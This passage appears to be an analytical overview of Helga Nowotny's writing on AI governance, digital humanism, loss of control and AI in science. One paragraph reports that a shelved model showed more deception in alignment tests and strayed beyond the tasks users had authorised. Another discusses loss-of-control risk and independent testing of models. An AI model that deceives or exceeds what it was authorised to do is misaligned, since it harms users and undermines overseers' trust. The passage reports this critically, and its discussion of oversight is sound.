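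Nowotny also argues that machines have only relative autonomy. In 2023 she listed what they needed from people: energy, maintenance and repairs, companies to run and finance them, and human brains to develop them further. She compares them to viruses, which cannot copy themselves without infecting a cell. The comparison is more worrying than reassuring, because a host may be unable to control a virus that depends on it completely. Similarly, a drone that needs people to charge its battery may select a target in seconds without them. Machines can also come to need people less as people hand over more of this work, and Nowotny herself expects people to cede more and more ground.

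She is aware of the danger, and her main example is autonomous weapons. She more usefully asks whether people have delegated too much, in which areas, and how they can keep a "meta-control" over the whole. The answer would have to differ from case to case, because nobody can reverse an air strike the way they can reverse a bad loan decision the next day.

In this argument, energy appears only as something that makes machines dependent on people. Herzfeld objects that the book opens with the Anthropocene, the epoch in which humans are transforming the planet, but never considers how much energy and water AI consumes. She suspects that Nowotny uses the term in a merely social sense, but Nowotny's introduction does discuss climate change, the loss of species and ocean acidification. This makes the omission harder to excuse. Nowotny complains there that people rarely think about digitalisation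 and sustainability together, and AI's electricity use is the most obvious link between them.

### Digital humanism

Nowotny has looked for practical answers in digital humanism, a movement whose supporters hold that people should design digital technology from human values and needs. According to TU Wien's *Summary of the Vienna Workshop on Digital Humanism* (2019), the university's computer scientists held the first international workshop on the subject in April 2019, with over 100 participants from universities, government, industry and civil society. Nowotny gave a talk on how human the digital future would be and sat on the closing panel. At the end the participants discussed a draft manifesto, which they finished online over the following weeks. Nowotny is one of the manifesto's listed authors, and more than 1,000 people have signed it.

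TU Wien's *Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism* (2019) calls for teaching computer science and its social effects from an early age. It also calls for regulators to intervene against technology monopolies and for laws to ensure that algorithms are accurate, fair, transparent and accountable. Its most specific demand is that humans must continue to make decisions that could affect human rights, with automated systems used only for support.

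The signatories also want people to shape technologies "instead of allowing technologies to shape humans". Taken literally, this is impossible if Nowotny is right about co-evolution, which the manifesto also mentions. On that view, the technologies people invent, such as writing, also change the people who use them. A more sensible reading is that the public should have a say in which technologies shape them and how.

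Under the manifesto, an employment service using a system like the Austrian jobseekers' algorithm would have to disclose how it calculates the score and check its accuracy for women and men separately. A caseworker would decide what support each person gets and be accountable for the decision. But Nowotny's own account of trust suggests that this last safeguard is weak. If people tend to believe that an algorithm knows more than they do, a busy caseworker will mostly follow the score, and the algorithm will in effect make the decision. A regulator would also need to know how often caseworkers depart from the score and whether anyone penalises them when they do.

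In March 2023 Nowotny and George Metakides presented the movement's statement on ChatGPT in TU Wien's lecture series, and in February 2026 she moderated an online lecture in the same series by Sayeed Choudhury of Carnegie Mellon's libraries. In *The Imperative of Openness in AI*, Choudhury (2026) argued that every layer of the technology "stack" from which developers build an AI system should be open. He also distinguished sovereignty from agency, with reference to countries that lack the resources to build their own foundation models, the large models on which other applications rest. Presumably such a country could still inspect and adapt an open model, and so have some agency without full independence.

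Openness would address a complaint Nowotny makes in her 2023 preface. She calls it perverse that companies respond to demands for more safety by becoming more secretive, which they justify by saying that openness would help people who want to exploit weaknesses. The companies have a point, though, because nobody can recall a model once others have copied it. Independent inspectors with access to closed systems could provide some of the same scrutiny at less risk, but they would not give a poor country a model of its own.

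### AI as a public good

Nowotny replies most fully to the charge of vagueness in the conclusion of the 2023 report, where she argues that AI must become a public good. She means that its benefits should be available to everyone, and that governments and citizens, rather than large corporations, should set the terms on which companies collect data and provide services. Economists use the term differently, for something that nobody can be excluded from and that one person can use without leaving less for others, such as street lighting. AI services do not fit that definition, since companies can charge for access and computing power is scarce. In the preface Nowotny adds that making AI a public good in her sense may take entirely new institutions, and a kind of law that lawmakers keep adjusting as people gain experience with AI.

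The report ends with three recommendations that she and the academy's steering committee agreed on. One is a public campaign, provisionally called "AI for citizens – citizens for AI", to explain how these systems work and where their limits are, with staff and money for an initial three years. Another is to fund basic AI research the way the European Research Council does, partly to offset the dominance of private money. She hopes researchers will then revive promising ideas that the field abandoned too early. The third is to research AI's social effects in areas that large companies are unlikely to study, taking account of citizens' experiences and needs.

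The report's three recommendations are definite enough for a government to carry out, so Herzfeld's criticism applies less to the report than to the book. Mager raises the harder question of whether Nowotny's wisdom would include radical measures against the climate crisis, global inequality and capitalist exploitation, and observes that the book leaves this to the reader's imagination. The report partly answers her, because taking control over the terms of AI away from large corporations would be a radical change. But its recommendations are for education and research, and a government could adopt all three without changing who owns the largest systems or what their owners may do with them.

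## Generative AI, existential risk and AI in science: her later essays

Nowotny's *In AI We Trust* is mainly about algorithms that estimate what people will do. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, raised a different problem because it imitates a person in conversation. In her 2023 preface to the German edition, Nowotny describes the release as a huge experiment. More than a million people used ChatGPT within a week, and nobody told them that they were taking part in a trial or that their reactions would show the company what could go wrong. Unlike the maker of a new medicine, OpenAI did not need official approval, and it had no protocol for limiting harm.

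Her complaint about consent applies less to people who chose to type questions into ChatGPT than to people who had no choice. These include teachers, who suddenly had to mark essays that a chatbot might have written, and writers whose texts the company had used for training.

### The illusion of control

From spring 2023, Nowotny gave a lecture, "The Illusion of Control", in several countries. Auditorium's announcement of the Rome lecture, *The illusion of control* (2023), gives the main question as whether people are losing control over machines or only ever had the illusion of it. For the Zurich version, *The Illusion of Control*, Nowotny (2023) drew on the Italian philosopher Giambattista Vico, who held in the early eighteenth century that we understand only what we make. She asked what happens if people no longer understand even that.

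Language models seem to be a case of this. Engineers write a training procedure, and a computer adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well. Nobody chooses the individual numbers, so an engineer can know every step of the procedure and still be unable to explain why the model gave a particular answer.

Vico's principle doesn't rule this out, however, because if people understand *only* what they make, making something is necessary for understanding it but may not be enough. Brewers made beer for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was, and they controlled the process fairly well by trial and error. Trial and error works when conditions stay much the same and a mistake ruins one batch. It is less reassuring for a chatbot that millions of people use in situations its makers never tried.

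In *The Illusion of Control*, an abstract for a philosophy congress in Munich, Nowotny also worries about the concentration of power among people who believe theirs has no limits. This is a separate problem, because a system could give its owner too much power even if the owner understood it perfectly.

When she gave the lecture in South Africa, she put more weight on wisdom and common sense. According to the host's report, AIMS South Africa's *The illusion of control Wisdom and regulation of AI* (2024), she accepted that machines can outperform people in parts of medicine, and said that in education "we must trust our children to use common sense and wisdom". But even sensible pupils often can't tell when a chatbot has made a mistake until they know something about the subject.

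### AlphaFold2 and research without friction

In *Bringing back friction* (2025), Nowotny turns from individual users to how groups solve problems. Her main example is AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shape a protein folds into. Finding the structure of a single protein could take an entire PhD, she writes, whereas AlphaFold2 has predicted about 200 million. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

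Nowotny thinks the AlphaFold2 team succeeded because it had conditions that universities can rarely offer. It had one clear goal, which the company treated as a top priority, and as much computing power as it wanted. Its members came from statistics, structural biology, computational chemistry, software engineering and other fields, and she suggests that those who knew little about proteins may have been freer to try new ideas. They were also willing to work with a black box, since AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's folded shape but doesn't show how the protein folds. Nowotny warned in her AI book against confusing prediction with understanding, but here she accepts that prediction alone can be very useful, provided biologists check the results in experiments.

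The team also had the Protein Data Bank, a public database to which thousands of scientists had uploaded their findings over many years. The Lisbon Council (2026), a think tank, uses AlphaFold to argue for Europe's public research infrastructure, in a policy brief based on discussions it held in partnership with Google. AlphaFold2 is a less pure example of research without friction than Nowotny suggests, because other people had to work out protein structures slowly and agree to share them before DeepMind could train it.

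She calls this way of working "AI interdisciplinarity". Normally, when a biologist and a statistician work together, they have to learn each other's terms and argue about what the problem is, and many such attempts fail. AI can combine knowledge from both fields without this process. Nowotny describes a project in which language models acted as specialists in different disciplines and held "team meetings" under the guidance of a human researcher. She sees it as part of an "industrialization of research", in which large teams divide up the work and aim for speed.

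Nowotny draws the theory behind this from Herbert Simon, whose work on election forecasts was discussed earlier. In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), Simon described the study of designed things as concerned with how things might be rather than how they are. Nowotny objects that he left out who decides what designed things are for.

### Problems that people disagree about

This omission matters little for protein folding, because everyone agrees on what counts as a right answer and a biologist can measure it. Nowotny worries that companies and public institutions now use similar methods for decisions in which people disagree about the aim, or about whether there is a problem at all. The software combines the available expert knowledge, smooths out the differences and quickly makes a recommendation. People may then treat the software as an objective arbiter, which reminds her of the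 Leviathan.

Smoothing out differences can fail even when the software has perfect information. Suppose, for example, that a town has to decide what to do with an empty square, and three equally large groups rank the options as follows.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | Park | Market | Car park |
| Traders | Market | Car park | Park |
| Commuters | Car park | Park | Market |

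Of three groups, two prefer the park to the market, two prefer the market to the car park, and two prefer the car park to the park. Whichever option the town picks, a majority would rather have one of the others. A program that recommends the park as "the consensus" has used some rule to break the tie, so whoever chose that rule has made the decision.

If the groups argue about it, they may find an option that was not on the list, such as a park with a Saturday market. A good program might suggest this too, and faster. Nowotny would presumably reply that people accept a compromise more readily when they have worked it out themselves. This empirical claim is plausible, but the essay contains no evidence for it.

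She also considers the usual safeguard, a right to appeal to a human being, but warns that the more an institution automates its decisions, the more likely it is to automate appeals.

Her alternative is a "humanistic" interdisciplinarity, in which researchers from the natural sciences, social sciences and humanities take time to reconsider what they want to achieve together. She thinks friction is useful here. In physics, nothing can start moving unless it can push off something else. In social life, disagreement and delay force people to explain their aims and give ideas time to mature. They also help to keep several approaches alive, which matters if the most popular one turns out to be wrong. She had already written about friction in 1998, in *The Necessity of Friction*, a volume edited by Nordal Åkerman, who used the example of war, where nothing goes exactly as planned.

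Nowotny admits that too much friction can cause havoc. She also writes that society still has plenty of it, including wars and groups that refuse to compromise, so her call to bring it back is slightly odd. She probably means a particular kind of friction in particular places. She cites the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, who argued that reducing friction in computing is easy but finding the right amount for each application is hard. The essay doesn't explain how to find that amount.

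She doesn't consider who bears the friction. A waiting period protects claimants when it comes before an office cuts their benefits, but harms them when it comes before the office pays. Companies also add friction on purpose when they make a subscription easy to start but hard to cancel. It might be sensible to slow down decisions that are hard to reverse, and to put the burden of delay on whoever has more power. This rule would be more useful to an official than the metaphor is.

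### Are warnings of extinction a distraction?

Some leading AI companies warn that future systems could wipe out humanity. In the friction essay, Nowotny calls such warnings "a willful distraction" from real concerns and points out that the companies keep developing the technology. She was less certain in 2023, when she only asked in the German preface whether people with an interest in distracting the public were behind such speculation. She also thought many of the reasons in that year's open letter for a six-month pause in AI development sounded sensible, but considered the pause itself hardly realistic.

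There is a good case for her suspicion. A company that describes its product as almost too powerful to control is also advertising it. If it adds that only its own engineers know how to keep the product safe, it gives governments a reason to leave the matter to the company. Politicians who spend their limited time on a hypothetical superintelligence also have less time for the harms that Nowotny considers urgent. These include lost jobs, digital addiction among the young, the use of people's data without consent or payment, and the energy and water that data centres consume, a topic Herzfeld had found missing from the book.

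But people outside the companies are worried too. In *Reframing AI loss of control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), who work at institutions such as Oxford, Cambridge and Cologne, describe extensive discussion of the subject among academics and governments as well as AI companies. This makes it hard to explain the whole debate as a public relations exercise, though it doesn't show that the danger is real. In *Theologin*, a September 2026 report by the Catholic news agency Kathpress, the Innsbruck philosopher Claudia Paganini takes a middle position, advising people to take warnings about loss of control seriously without dramatising them.

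Nowotny's inference from the companies' behaviour is also weaker than it looks. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two companies believes the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both continue, 9% if it alone stops, and 2% if both stop. A company that stopped alone would give up its business to reduce the risk by one percentage point. It might therefore continue, sincerely warn the public and ask governments to stop both companies at once. A cynical company would also warn and continue, so we can't tell from this behaviour whether a company is sincere. Better evidence would be whether it makes real sacrifices or supports rules that would bind it.

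Two events in late 2026, about a year after the essay, provide some evidence of this kind. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

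Both decisions are evidence that the warnings are more than talk, but they were voluntary and fairly small. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during the delay. Nowotny could reasonably say that the companies still carry on and set their own terms.

The OpenAI case also makes it harder to separate present harms from future ones. According to the Wall Street Journal, the shelved model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised. Such behaviour could harm a customer today, and researchers who fear a loss of control worry about it in more capable systems. Some remedies would help with both. JETZT's *Vergiss deinen Arbeitsplatz, angeblich gefährdet KI die Menschheit* (2026) reports that a group of states including Austria is demanding that independent experts test new models before release,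 that governments tell each other about serious incidents, and that an international body carry out inspections. People can support independent tests without agreeing on the risk of extinction, though attention and money can still run short.

Nowotny thinks AI is unlikely to wipe out humanity. Her only real argument is that humans are still the ones who kill each other, which is true but is weak evidence about systems that do not exist yet. Her view is also hard to reconcile with the lecture on control. If the companies neither understand their systems nor control them as well as they think, there is more reason to take the possibility of losing control seriously. Her view requires that such a loss would probably stay limited, but she does not argue for this.

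Many researchers nonetheless share her emphasis on the present. In *KI*, an article from the Austrian Academy of Sciences (ÖAW), three academy researchers respond to extinction warnings from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI by discussing current dangers.

### Who pays for AI research

Independent tests require people outside the companies who can run them. Nowotny wrote in the German preface that no university had the computing power or the data to check the companies' promises about safety, and that companies were recruiting the best researchers early in their careers. She spoke of an "industrial takeover" of public research.

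In the friction essay she says twice that about 90% of the funding for AI research is private, but gives no source. Robert Bosch Stiftung's *Funding a revolution* also describes AI research as predominantly privately funded, without giving a percentage. Elephant in the Lab, an online journal about the research system, reports that computing power, data and expertise have shifted dramatically from public institutions to companies over the past decade.

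The exact private share of spending on AI research is hard to establish. Open Future's *From Frameworks to Factories* (2026), a study of how the EU funds AI, has separate sections on the difficulties of analysing public and private spending. The share depends heavily on what counts as research. If companies spend 90 and governments 10, the private share is 90%. But if 60 of the companies' 90 pays for data centres that mainly serve customers, only 30 goes to research and the private share falls to 75%. Nowotny's figure is best treated as a rough indication that private money dominates.

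An early European response is RAISE, a virtual institute that the European Commission designed to pool computing power, data, talent and research funding from the EU, its member states and the private sector. Tarkowski and Sieker (2026) stress in *European Public AI* that the few companies that control AI, from computing power to finished applications, are not European, so Europe also has the problem of depending on foreign suppliers.

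Nowotny thinks the funding gap makes it much harder to turn AI into a public good, by which she means something that benefits everyone. But the gap may matter less for safety testing than she suggests. Running a finished model costs far less than training one, so a law that gave independent researchers access to the companies' models could support a good deal of testing with modest public money. Universities would need much more to develop competing models.

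### Will AI replace researchers?

In October 2025, Nowotny wrote that AI would not replace human researchers in the foreseeable future. She expected it to join research teams as an artificial "co-worker", with people in charge. She also thought that AI would most probably never imagine, as humans do, how things might be.

Mathematics has since moved faster than this suggests, and "co-worker" is too modest a description of the AI's role in some recent work. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to certain hard problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. In November, Sanjeev Khanna and two colleagues published a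 faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. They wrote that AI had generated all the main ideas, while they verified, simplified and clarified them.

These results fit Nowotny's distinction between kinds of problem better than they fit her forecast. A mathematical conjecture is about as well defined as a problem can be, and a computer can check a formal proof line by line. In much of science, somebody still has to run an experiment. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

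A backlog can grow even when every stage of research gets faster. Suppose a laboratory thinks of 10 hypotheses a month and tests 8, adding 2 to its backlog. If AI helps it think of 20 and test 12, the backlog grows by 8 a month instead. The survey relies on scientists' own reports, and two of the organisations behind it sell or develop AI. Still, it suggests that Nowotny is too quick to treat the acceleration of research as one general effect. For now, testing keeps many researchers busy, though this could change as laboratories automate more of their experiments.

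Leonhard Dobusch proposes a more lasting role for people. In *Science Was and Can Never Be Value-Free* (governance across borders, 2026), he argues that humans may keep perhaps the most important part of science, deciding what questions are worth asking and what purposes research should serve. Nowotny raises a similar point when she asks who chooses the goals of artificial things. But even if both are right, this may not save many jobs, since a laboratory of fifty people might need only five of them to choose its questions.

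The people who choose will also need to have learned how research works. In *Science Integrity in the Age of AI*, a 2026 note on a group discussion, Nowotny reports that AI is taking over tasks that graduate students used to do, and that this way of learning science and its norms will disappear. The participants also feared "false expertise", where AI lets researchers do things they do not understand and cannot answer for. They did not blame AI alone, since scientific publishing was already in trouble. Nowotny herself singles out mathematics as fully exposed to AI and calls the recommendations of the June 2026 Leiden Declaration on AI and Mathematics exemplary.

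The prediction about graduate training is probably too strong, because universities can still set these tasks as exercises, just as schools teach arithmetic to children who own calculators. The difficulty is partly financial, since supervisors used to pay students to analyse data because the project needed it, and the students learned by doing it. Once AI can do the analysis cheaply, someone has to pay for the learning separately.

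Nowotny also uses AI in her own research. She, the social psychologist Saadi Lahlou and others run the Socioscope, a project about local initiatives that try to make food more sustainable. They study how these initiatives interact with the larger organisations that provide resources but also impose rules, and what makes wider change succeed. AI helps them collect and analyse far more high-quality data than social scientists could usually handle. According to the list of invited lectures on Nowotny's website, she and Lahlou presented the project in Paris in June 2026 as "large scale qualitative research", eleven days before she spoke about AI in science at the Lindau meeting of Nobel laureates.

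The Socioscope would be a good place to test her ideas about friction. Qualitative researchers often learn most from the interview that does not fit the pattern, and software that summarises thousands of interviews may leave it out. The team could have people read a random sample of the interviews without seeing the software's summaries, note the objections and unusual cases, and then count how many are missing from the summaries.
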